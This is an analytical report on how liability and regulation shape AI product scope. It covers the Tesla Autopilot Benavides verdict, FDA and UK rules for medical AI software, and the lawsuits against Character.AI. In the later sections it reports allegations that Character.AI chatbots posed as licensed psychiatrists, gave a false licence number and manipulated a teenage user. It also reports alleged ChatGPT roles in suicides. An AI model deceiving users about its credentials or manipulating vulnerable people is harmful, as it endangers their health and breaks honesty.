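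A Level 2 system protects its maker from liability only to the extent that courts accept that the driver was to blame. Tesla had relied on this argument for years, often successfully. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, Tesla's more basic Level 2 system, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Other cases had ended in settlement or dismissal.

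The *Benavides* case arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home along a two-lane country road with Autopilot on. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

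McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and that he would have seen the junction from far away if he had looked up. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, and did not brake or warn him about any of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot had shut itself off for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. McGee often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then drive. It had already shut off once on the drive that ended in the crash.

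The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on country roads. The lower speed limit suggests that the car could already detect what kind of road it was on, so Tesla could perhaps have blocked Autosteer on country roads.

The plaintiffs proposed three safer designs: restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, using a camera to check that drivers were watching, and making the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The first would have narrowed the system's scope, and the other two would have added safeguards. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have looked for his phone in an ordinary car.

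Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide whether Autopilot was defective. She held that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She also allowed a failure-to-warn claim, partly because drivers might struggle to find the system's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

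In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as Tesla's share of the compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Before the trial, Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer, about a quarter of the total, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla asked for a new trial or a much smaller award, but Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August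 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case.

The punitive award may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court blocked punitive damages in another fatal Tesla crash because the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Tesla's supporters in the *Benavides* appeal rely on that ruling.

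### How much protection supervision still gives

The verdict weakens Tesla's protection most when the victim is a bystander, because bystanders share no blame for the crash. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, however, the victim has been the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. In most states, a driver who is 67% to blame recovers nothing, so Tesla would have owed McGee nothing if he had been the one injured.

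Even when the victim is a bystander, having a driver supervise the system reduces the compensation a company owes. The jury put the total loss at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million, or about 33%. In the example with three uses, a company that paid 33% of the harm from use C would make $1.5 million a year from it with care and $1 million without, so it would keep C and take care. Similarly, a carmaker could let its system drive on the same roads but check more strictly that drivers are watching them.

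Punitive damages reverse this result. They bring Tesla's total bill to $243 million, almost twice the whole loss. A company that paid for C's harm at that rate would lose about $5.5 million a year even if it took care, so it would drop C. If the court reduced the punitive damages as the three states propose, Tesla would still owe about $170 million, more than the whole loss.

But other crashes may not lead to such an award. The jury heard that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had allegedly deleted crash data. A company that describes its system accurately and preserves its records may owe only its share of the compensation. The risk of punitive damages therefore gives carmakers a strong reason to change how they advertise and monitor a supervised system, but a weaker reason to stop offering it on most roads.

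The case also bears on Weil's prediction that courts will not question what a company chose to build. The judge let the plaintiffs ask the jury to treat a smaller operational design domain as a safer design. The plaintiffs also argued for better monitoring, so it is hard to know how much the choice of roads influenced the verdict.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the appeal by business and insurance groups, predicts that carmakers will abandon new safety features if the verdict against Tesla stands. It argues that Tesla is being held liable for adding one helpful technology without adding several others, none of which was standard in 2019. It also warns that extra features bring their own dangers. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake needlessly and be hit from behind.

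Carmakers' behaviour since the verdict does not yet support the prediction. In April 2026, eight months after the verdict, S&P Global reported that Ford, General Motors and Rivian were bringing hands-free Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise, to more models and markets. Mercedes and BMW were replacing Level 3 with Level 2. The carmakers may be waiting for the appeal, or may expect to avoid Tesla's mistakes.

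### What Tesla changed

Tesla's clearest change was to add "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, "Full Self-Driving". *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla did this after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. The word was in use by 2024, before the *Benavides* trial, so the verdict cannot have caused the change. The new name describes the driver's job more accurately but does not limit the system to fewer roads.

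Since the verdict, Tesla has continued to promote the system to a wide range of drivers. In July 2026, it published a video of a 93-year-old woman using Full Self-Driving for errands and family visits. Tesla's instructions still require an attentive driver. Lawyers interviewed by Osmonbekov warned that people with slow reactions or poor eyesight, who may benefit most from such a system, are often the least able to supervise it. Federal regulators are investigating whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond when the system ran red lights.

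One of the plaintiffs' arguments against Autopilot is also weaker against Full Self-Driving. In 2019, Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was for highways, but the car let McGee use it elsewhere. A company can remove this mismatch by blocking the system on other roads, or by improving it and offering it for those roads too. Tesla offers Full Self-Driving for city streets, so a plaintiff who sues over a crash there can no longer argue merely that the car allowed the system on a road the manual excluded. The plaintiff can still argue that the system handles such roads badly or does too little to keep drivers attentive.

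Changing the law would protect Tesla more reliably than changing a manual. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Koopman's proposal on inattention

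Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, would move the law in the opposite direction. He proposes that when a supervised car crashes because its driver was not paying attention, courts should presume that the car was defective. He reasons that people predictably stop watching a machine that usually drives well, so a company that depends on drivers' attention should make sure they stay attentive.

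In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs needed experts to explain what was wrong with Tesla's monitoring. Under a rebuttable presumption against it, Tesla would have had to show that its monitoring was adequate. That would have been difficult, because the car had recorded 23 shutdowns of Autopilot and still let McGee turn it back on within moments. A company that monitored drivers with a camera and locked repeat offenders out for longer would have a stronger defense.

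The main objection is that drivers also look at their phones in cars without automation. A presumption could make a carmaker pay for crashes that would have happened anyway, unless the carmaker could prove that its system made no difference. If the presumption also let inattentive drivers recover for their own injuries, they would have less reason to watch the road. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, experts who aren't liable for bad advice similarly stop checking it. Limiting the presumption to claims by bystanders would avoid much of this problem, because drivers would still bear the cost of their own injuries.

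Koopman's rule would probably affect how carmakers monitor drivers before it affected where they let the system drive. A carmaker with reliable monitoring could rebut the presumption on any road, so it could still let the system drive widely. A carmaker that could not keep its drivers attentive would have to pay for more of their crashes, and might then restrict the system to roads where a brief lapse in attention does less harm.

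## Medical software: how a stated purpose decides which rules apply

The maker of medical software sets its scope largely by stating what the software is for, whereas a carmaker sets the scope of a driving system by choosing which roads, speeds and weather it will handle. The stated purpose also helps determine whether a regulator must review the software before it goes on sale.

This kind of review, called premarket regulation, is separate from liability. A regulator can keep a product off the market even if it has never hurt anyone. Liability starts with an injury, and a court can hold the maker responsible whether or not a regulator examined the product. The fact that regulation narrowed a medical product therefore doesn't show that fear of lawsuits would have narrowed it too.

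### How software becomes a medical device

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, so the FDA starts by establishing the *intended use*. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes this as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. Evidence of that intent includes the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

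The next step is to check whether Congress has excluded the function. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. These include software for clinic administration, for keeping patient records, and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to any disease, as well as some software that advises doctors.

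Even if a function remains a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements, including review, if it considers the risk low. This is called *enforcement discretion*, and it may apply to an app that reminds patients with a chronic disease to take their medicine.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall into Class II, for moderate risk, and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no such product exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify a new type of device. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

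British law is similar. A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, which regulators identify from the labeling, instructions and promotional material, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The intended purpose also determines the risk class, which rises from Class I through IIa and IIb to III. Software allows "direct diagnosis" if it gives a diagnosis or decisive information for one. Software for the public can also meet that definition if it only indicates what condition a user may have.

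### The exemption for software that advises doctors

Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the American exemption for clinical decision support. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines. It must give recommendations that support a health professional's decisions about patients. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, rather than have to take it on trust.

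A program that reads a patient's record and suggests antibiotics to a doctor, citing the guideline behind each suggestion, could meet all four criteria. A program that finds tumours in chest scans fails the first, even if it explains its findings clearly. A symptom checker for patients fails the third because no professional receives the advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that FDA issued in January, confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device functions for patients and caregivers.

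The January guidance relaxed the third criterion. The FDA had previously objected to software that gave a doctor one answer instead of several options. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that such conditions went beyond the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency now uses enforcement discretion if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* stresses that such software is not exempt and that the FDA could reverse this policy. A company that relies on the policy therefore has less legal certainty than one whose product meets the statutory test.

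The FDA also moved its concerns about urgent decisions and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement, to the fourth criterion. A doctor with seconds to act can't review the basis for a recommendation, so emergency software may still need authorisation. An opinion article, STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), nevertheless warned that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA review. (Generative AI produces new text or images, as chatbots do.)

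The relaxed policy reduces one cost of offering diagnostic suggestions to doctors, so companies may sell them a broader range of software. But the policy does not change who pays if a suggestion harms a patient.

### What a company gains by not naming a purpose

Being able to discuss a tumour does not by itself make a chatbot a medical device. According to the FDA's 2024 paper, foundation models (general-purpose models) are generally not intended for use as devices. If another company builds one into a product for diagnosing cancer, the product may be a device, and that company must show that it is safe and effective.

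The maker of a general chatbot can avoid regulation by leaving diagnosis off its list of uses, even if the chatbot can diagnose. The maker of a narrow diagnostic tool cannot do this, because it has to tell hospitals what the tool is for. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether two popular language models could be led to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. Both readily did so across a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised neither for that purpose.

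An invented example shows how regulation and liability differ in their effects. Suppose a chatbot already interprets symptoms. Its maker would earn an extra $2 million a year by advertising it for diagnosis, but trials, FDA review and monitoring would cost $3 million. The maker would lose $1 million, so it leaves the word "diagnosis" out of its advertising, and the chatbot answers the same questions as before.

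Now suppose the answers cause $4 million of harm a year and victims recover half of it, so the maker owes $2 million. Leaving out the word reduces this sum only if courts treat the harm as less foreseeable or users as expecting less. To reduce it reliably, the maker must improve or block the answers. So device regulation can encourage a company to change its wording, while liability gives it more reason to change the product.

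FDA authorisation does not remove liability either. The protection that the Supreme Court gave some devices in *Riegel* does not cover those cleared through 510(k). The Court had declined to protect them in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) because the 510(k) procedure focuses on equivalence to an older product. Most makers of AI devices therefore have to satisfy the FDA and can still be sued. A company whose general chatbot stays outside device law only has to face the risk of being sued.

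An injured patient cannot sue just because a chatbot lacked FDA authorisation, since only the government can enforce the device statute. The patient needs a separate claim, such as negligence or a design defect, although some state courts accept the breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence.

### IDx-DR

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is a very narrow medical product that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic worker photographs both the patient's eyes with a specified camera, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. In 2018, the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route for adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy.

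Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its software's performance. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, has argued that this is fair only when a clinic uses the product properly and for its authorised purpose. Family doctors use the software because they cannot make the diagnosis themselves, so they cannot catch its mistakes.

The product's narrow scope makes this promise easier to keep. In the trial behind the authorisation, the software identified about 87% of patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. If a clinic tested 1,000 patients and 200 had more than mild retinopathy, the software would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 others unnecessarily. A company whose chatbot answers questions about every disease has no comparable figures for estimating its liability.

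Like Mercedes with Drive Pilot, Digital Diagnostics combined high autonomy with narrow scope and accepted responsibility for the result. Both cases fit the prediction that companies build narrowly when they expect to pay for errors. But the FDA would have required a specific purpose and evidence for it even if doctors had borne all the liability. Accepting responsibility also helped the company sell IDx-DR to doctors who might otherwise have feared being blamed for its errors. The case is therefore stronger evidence that narrow scope makes liability bearable than that companies choose narrow scope because of liability.

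### UpDoc

UpDoc's diabetes app shows how a company can put a language model inside a narrow product. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 as a prescription-only app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), a doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking. The software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules.

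Unless the doctor sets another limit, the software can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time, so a patient on 20 units could go up or down by at most 4. It can reduce a dose daily, but it waits three to ten days before increasing one, depending on the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't mention, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

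According to the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc's language model conducts the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. This removes the risk that the model will invent a dose, but not the risk that it will misunderstand the patient. Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, argues that the main danger is now a missed symptom or a wrong unit, which could lead the algorithm to a wrong dose. Shrestha's company sells advice on FDA applications and so has an interest in presenting UpDoc's route as one that others can copy, but the point about errors follows from the design.

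The app's narrow purpose also made FDA review easier. UpDoc claimed substantial equivalence to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. The FDA accepted tests of the software, its security and its usability, and required no clinical trial. An app that offered to manage any illness would have had no such predecessor, so it would probably have needed the De Novo route and far more evidence.

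The clearance also limits how the product can grow. UpDoc may add languages, new insulins and some dosing features without applying again, but FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires every such change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. A major change in the intended use would need a new application. This limit on scope applies even if UpDoc is never sued.

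### Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI

UpDoc announced the clearance only on 25 June 2026, calling the app the first medical software of its kind to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Official statements seem to contradict this. The Congressional Research Service wrote earlier that month that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In September, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no "generative AI-enabled device".

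The most likely explanation is a difference in definitions. In its 2024 paper, the FDA applies the term only to devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's main output is the dose, which comes from the fixed algorithm. In the clearance documents, the FDA treats chat and voice mainly as ways to enter data and does not mention language models. On this reading, UpDoc's device contains generative AI but does not meet the FDA's definition of a generative AI device.

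The FDA has not confirmed this explanation, and it is disputable. Patients report their data and receive their instructions through the conversation, so it could be called integral to how the app works. Shrestha also says the June announcement may have referred to a later version with new functions, though McGuireWoods and Steptoe both link it to the December clearance. In any case, the FDA has not authorised a language model to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment.

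The industry is trying to extend that boundary. Steptoe expects each new product to leave a little more of the decision to the model. In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. The initiative also includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. McGuireWoods thinks clinical AI will probably keep supporting clinicians rather than replace them, partly because state laws restrict who may practise medicine.

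### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA released its new guidance on decision support. Users can upload their medical records, and the chatbot will explain their test results, help them prepare for appointments and discuss their wellbeing. Chatbots now attach medical disclaimers to their answers less often than they used to, but OpenAI's announcement described the product as designed to support medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

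Harvard students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this sentence does not keep the product outside device law. The FDA can regulate a product with many functions if even one of them has a medical purpose. To decide what a company intends, the agency can consider how the company designed the product and how customers use it, as well as how it is advertised. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and many will use the new product to avoid the expense of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile reason that if OpenAI does not stop the product from diagnosing a cough or a blemish, diagnosis is part of its design and therefore of its intended use.

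The best reply is that a company can expect a use without intending it. People also type their symptoms into search engines, which have no guardrail against diagnosis. If a missing guardrail were enough to prove intent, almost every general tool that answers questions would become a medical device. The FDA's regulation lets the agency treat known use as evidence of intent. Since 2021, however, under the same regulation, a company's knowledge that health professionals use an authorised device in a new way has not been enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. This rule does not cover ChatGPT Health, which has no authorisation and serves consumers, but it shows that the FDA does not equate knowledge with intent.

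This reply works better for ordinary ChatGPT than for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI gave a medical name and which invites users to upload their own records. The FDA's 2024 paper lists software that analyses a patient's data and gives the patient a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation among the devices it focuses on. OpenAI's description of the product is therefore much less convincing if the chatbot tells a user that their results and symptoms point to a particular disease than if it explains what a cholesterol test measures, much as a reference book would.

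The FDA has not endorsed the students' argument. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview. McCarty (2026) thought OpenAI would attract the agency's attention if professionals used the product described in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*.

OpenAI behaves as the second position would predict, offering a broad health product but disclaiming the use most likely to bring it under regulation. But the disclaimer is poor evidence about liability, because OpenAI would have had a reason to write it even if nobody could sue, and it may offer little protection against a claim by someone who relied on a wrong answer.

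### TORTUS and Numan

Two British companies have had to consider openly whether a new function would change their legal position. On 5 February 2026, the MHRA held a workshop on their products as part of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials examine how the rules apply to AI. Participants came from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups, and their views are not MHRA policy.

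TORTUS makes software that transcribes medical consultations and drafts notes and letters. The company has declared it a Class I device, the lowest class. If the software began to suggest diagnoses or support clinical decisions, it would probably move to a higher class, where an outside body normally has to assess the product.

TORTUS's software might also become subject to different rules without the company adding any features. The FDA's 2024 paper describes a program that is supposed to summarise a conversation between doctor and patient but hallucinates a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. The software has then done something outside its intended purpose, even though the company has not changed that purpose. TORTUS relies on clinicians to check its notes, and the workshop's participants feared that clinicians would check less often as the software proved accurate.

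Numan, an online healthcare provider, offers Nu, a health coach based on a language model. Nu is not a medical device because Numan describes it as a wellness tool. Numan plans to let Nu explain users' own blood test results. Participants thought Nu would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or once Numan claimed it could manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

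Participants also found the boundary hard to draw. They were unsure whether telling someone they are anaemic counts as a diagnosis if telling them they have low iron does not. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally about lifestyle, but it might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs. Participants were less inclined to see "You may have this disease" as medical advice than "You have this disease". A company could therefore reduce its regulatory risk by softening the wording while keeping the same function.

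The participants thought a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not settle which rules apply, and that a regulator should look at what the product does. They recommended guardrails that restrict answers to defined uses or switch off diagnostic outputs. They recognised that a company could lose customers by adding these guardrails, since people may turn to general chatbots without them. They also recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

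Numan was seeking clarity about a feature similar to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had already announced in January. At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Device law and data protection law may both have been reasons, so it is unclear which of them limited where the product was offered.

The workshop report does not record whether either company went ahead, but it does show that companies consider their legal class before they add a function. Suzanne Levy Friedman, an American lawyer and partner at Honigman, sees the same caution. She told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so companies concentrate on administrative work and on following up established guidelines until the FDA clarifies its requirements.

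Some companies add personalized features that remain unregulated. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, introduced a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users wellness recommendations based on their own data, and told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need FDA review. This is good evidence that legal rules limit which medical uses companies offer, but these rules concern premarket review, and companies respond partly by describing a use differently.

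### Lawsuits over health advice

The lawsuits against chatbot companies do not depend on whether a chatbot is a medical device. The dozen cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and mental health harm now form a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to Steptoe. The FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, but OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

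These plaintiffs can rely on foreseeable use, which OpenAI's figure supports, without proving that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be used for therapy. The same figure might not be enough to make ChatGPT a medical device, since that would require intent.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one of them gave an invalid licence number. What a product claims to be is central to this case, as it is in device law. A company could respond by preventing its characters from claiming medical qualifications while still letting them discuss mental health with anyone. The San Francisco cases give companies more reason to change the conversations themselves.

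Some states have gone further by banning therapy provided by AI. Illinois did so in August 2025 and Rhode Island in June 2026. Such a ban can narrow what a company offers in a state without anyone having to prove an injury. These disputes all concern mental health, so they are weak evidence of how courts would treat a chatbot that misread a blood test or missed a cancer.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

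On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. On its web page, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) would rate each software function on two scales. The first is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The second is how autonomously the software acts, with four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting alone. Software that explains a routine blood test would rank low on both scales, and software that changed insulin doses unsupervised would rank high on both. Because the second scale measures autonomy rather than scope, a chatbot that gives general information about a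 thousand diseases could rank below a program that treats one disease on its own.

The proposed tests could affect scope more directly. The FDA usually expects a maker to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The agency acknowledges in the paper that this may be impractical for generative AI because the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is therefore considering a method loosely based on how doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. It would then have to perform well in more realistic conditions, for example by running alongside clinicians without influencing their decisions.

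Makers now have a strong reason to choose a narrow purpose, because they can test a narrow product thoroughly and may find an older device to compare it with. If the FDA accepted exam-style testing, a company might win authorisation for a much broader product, just as a doctor's licence covers far more than the questions in the exam. However, Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how a company should define the requirements for a product with such variable outputs.

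The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that it has been reluctant to do this in practice. But it is now trying something similar in a pilot programme, TEMPO, which exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from patients. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

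Developers of general-purpose models would have a limited role. The FDA would assess the finished device, and the device maker would have to detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. The developer could thus sell its model to many medical companies without giving the model a medical purpose of its own. Its position would resemble that of the valve supplier in American product liability law, although the FDA's division of responsibility would not bind a court.

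The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. This matters for general chatbots because the new tests would apply only to products that meet the definition. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating risk on two scales but insists that the framework should not cover tools outside the statutory definition. Some patient advocates disagree. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

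The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Until then, a company that wants to sell a language model for diagnosis must apply under rules written for more predictable software, but a general chatbot can continue to answer medical questions unless the FDA decides that the company selling it intends it for a medical purpose.

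## Chatbots and agents: what companies changed after they were sued

Lawsuits against chatbot companies test the three positions more directly than device law does, because the companies faced specific accusations on known dates and publicly announced many of their changes. A company can respond by removing a function for everyone, withholding it from one group of users, or changing how the chatbot behaves in certain conversations. The first is the clearest way to narrow a product's scope.

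### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people chat with artificial characters and create new ones. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it soon after he turned 14 in April 2023 and killed himself the following February. Garcia sued in October 2024, arguing that the company had designed the app to manipulate users like him, with chatbots that posed as real people and as lovers, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

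On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims. She held that the app was a product insofar as those claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". By this reasoning, a missing age check could be a defect, but a character's gloomy opinions might not be. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to base claims on features such as weak age checks and human-like behaviour, which a company can often change without banning any topic.

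Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. But she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech because, Futurism reported, the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the decision to encourage more lawsuits but warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope.

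### Whether the lawsuit came first

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in several steps, and other pressures grew over the same period.

| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Limits sexual chat with minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
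| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry; Garcia testifies to the Senate | |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots; two senators announce a bill | Announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | | Ends it |
| January 2026 | | Agrees to settle with Garcia and other families |

Character.AI introduced its first limits on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Its staff must have started work on them earlier, perhaps because they expected the lawsuit or because of the death. These limits and the separate model for teenagers changed how the characters behaved, but teenagers could still talk to them about most subjects.

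Character.AI went much further in the changes it announced on 29 October 2025. It capped under-18s' chat time at two hours a day and planned to end their open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It also introduced a system for checking users' ages. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The ban affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

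No law required the ban. California's new law, which was not yet in force, required safeguards such as reminders that the chatbot was not human, and the Senate bill was a day old. According to K-12 Dive, the company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the harm comes from the conversation itself, filtering certain topics will not prevent it, which explains why the company excluded a group of users instead.

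Its explanation did not mention the lawsuits, but a company still defending itself in court has good reason not to. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the ruling, but only seven weeks after the FTC began its inquiry. This timing suggests that regulators had more to do with the ban than the threat of damages did. However, the lawsuits also helped create the other pressures. *Litigation Case Study*, by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, says that cases like Garcia's spurred the chatbot bills that seven states introduced in 2025.

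The ban also cost Character.AI little. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million, so if minors had spent as much as adults, the company would have given up at most about $530,000 a month. Like DuPont when it refused to supply implant makers, Character.AI dropped customers who brought in little money and a lot of legal risk. It kept the same function for adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that it left in place the features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent.

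The settlement came after the ban, so it cannot have caused it. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). As a result, no jury decided whether open-ended chat with a 14-year-old was a design defect.

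### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances suggest that liability did not drive it out of business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Even if it had matched its record monthly revenue every month, it would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company called its legal costs a contributing cause but described a business that was unsustainable even without them.

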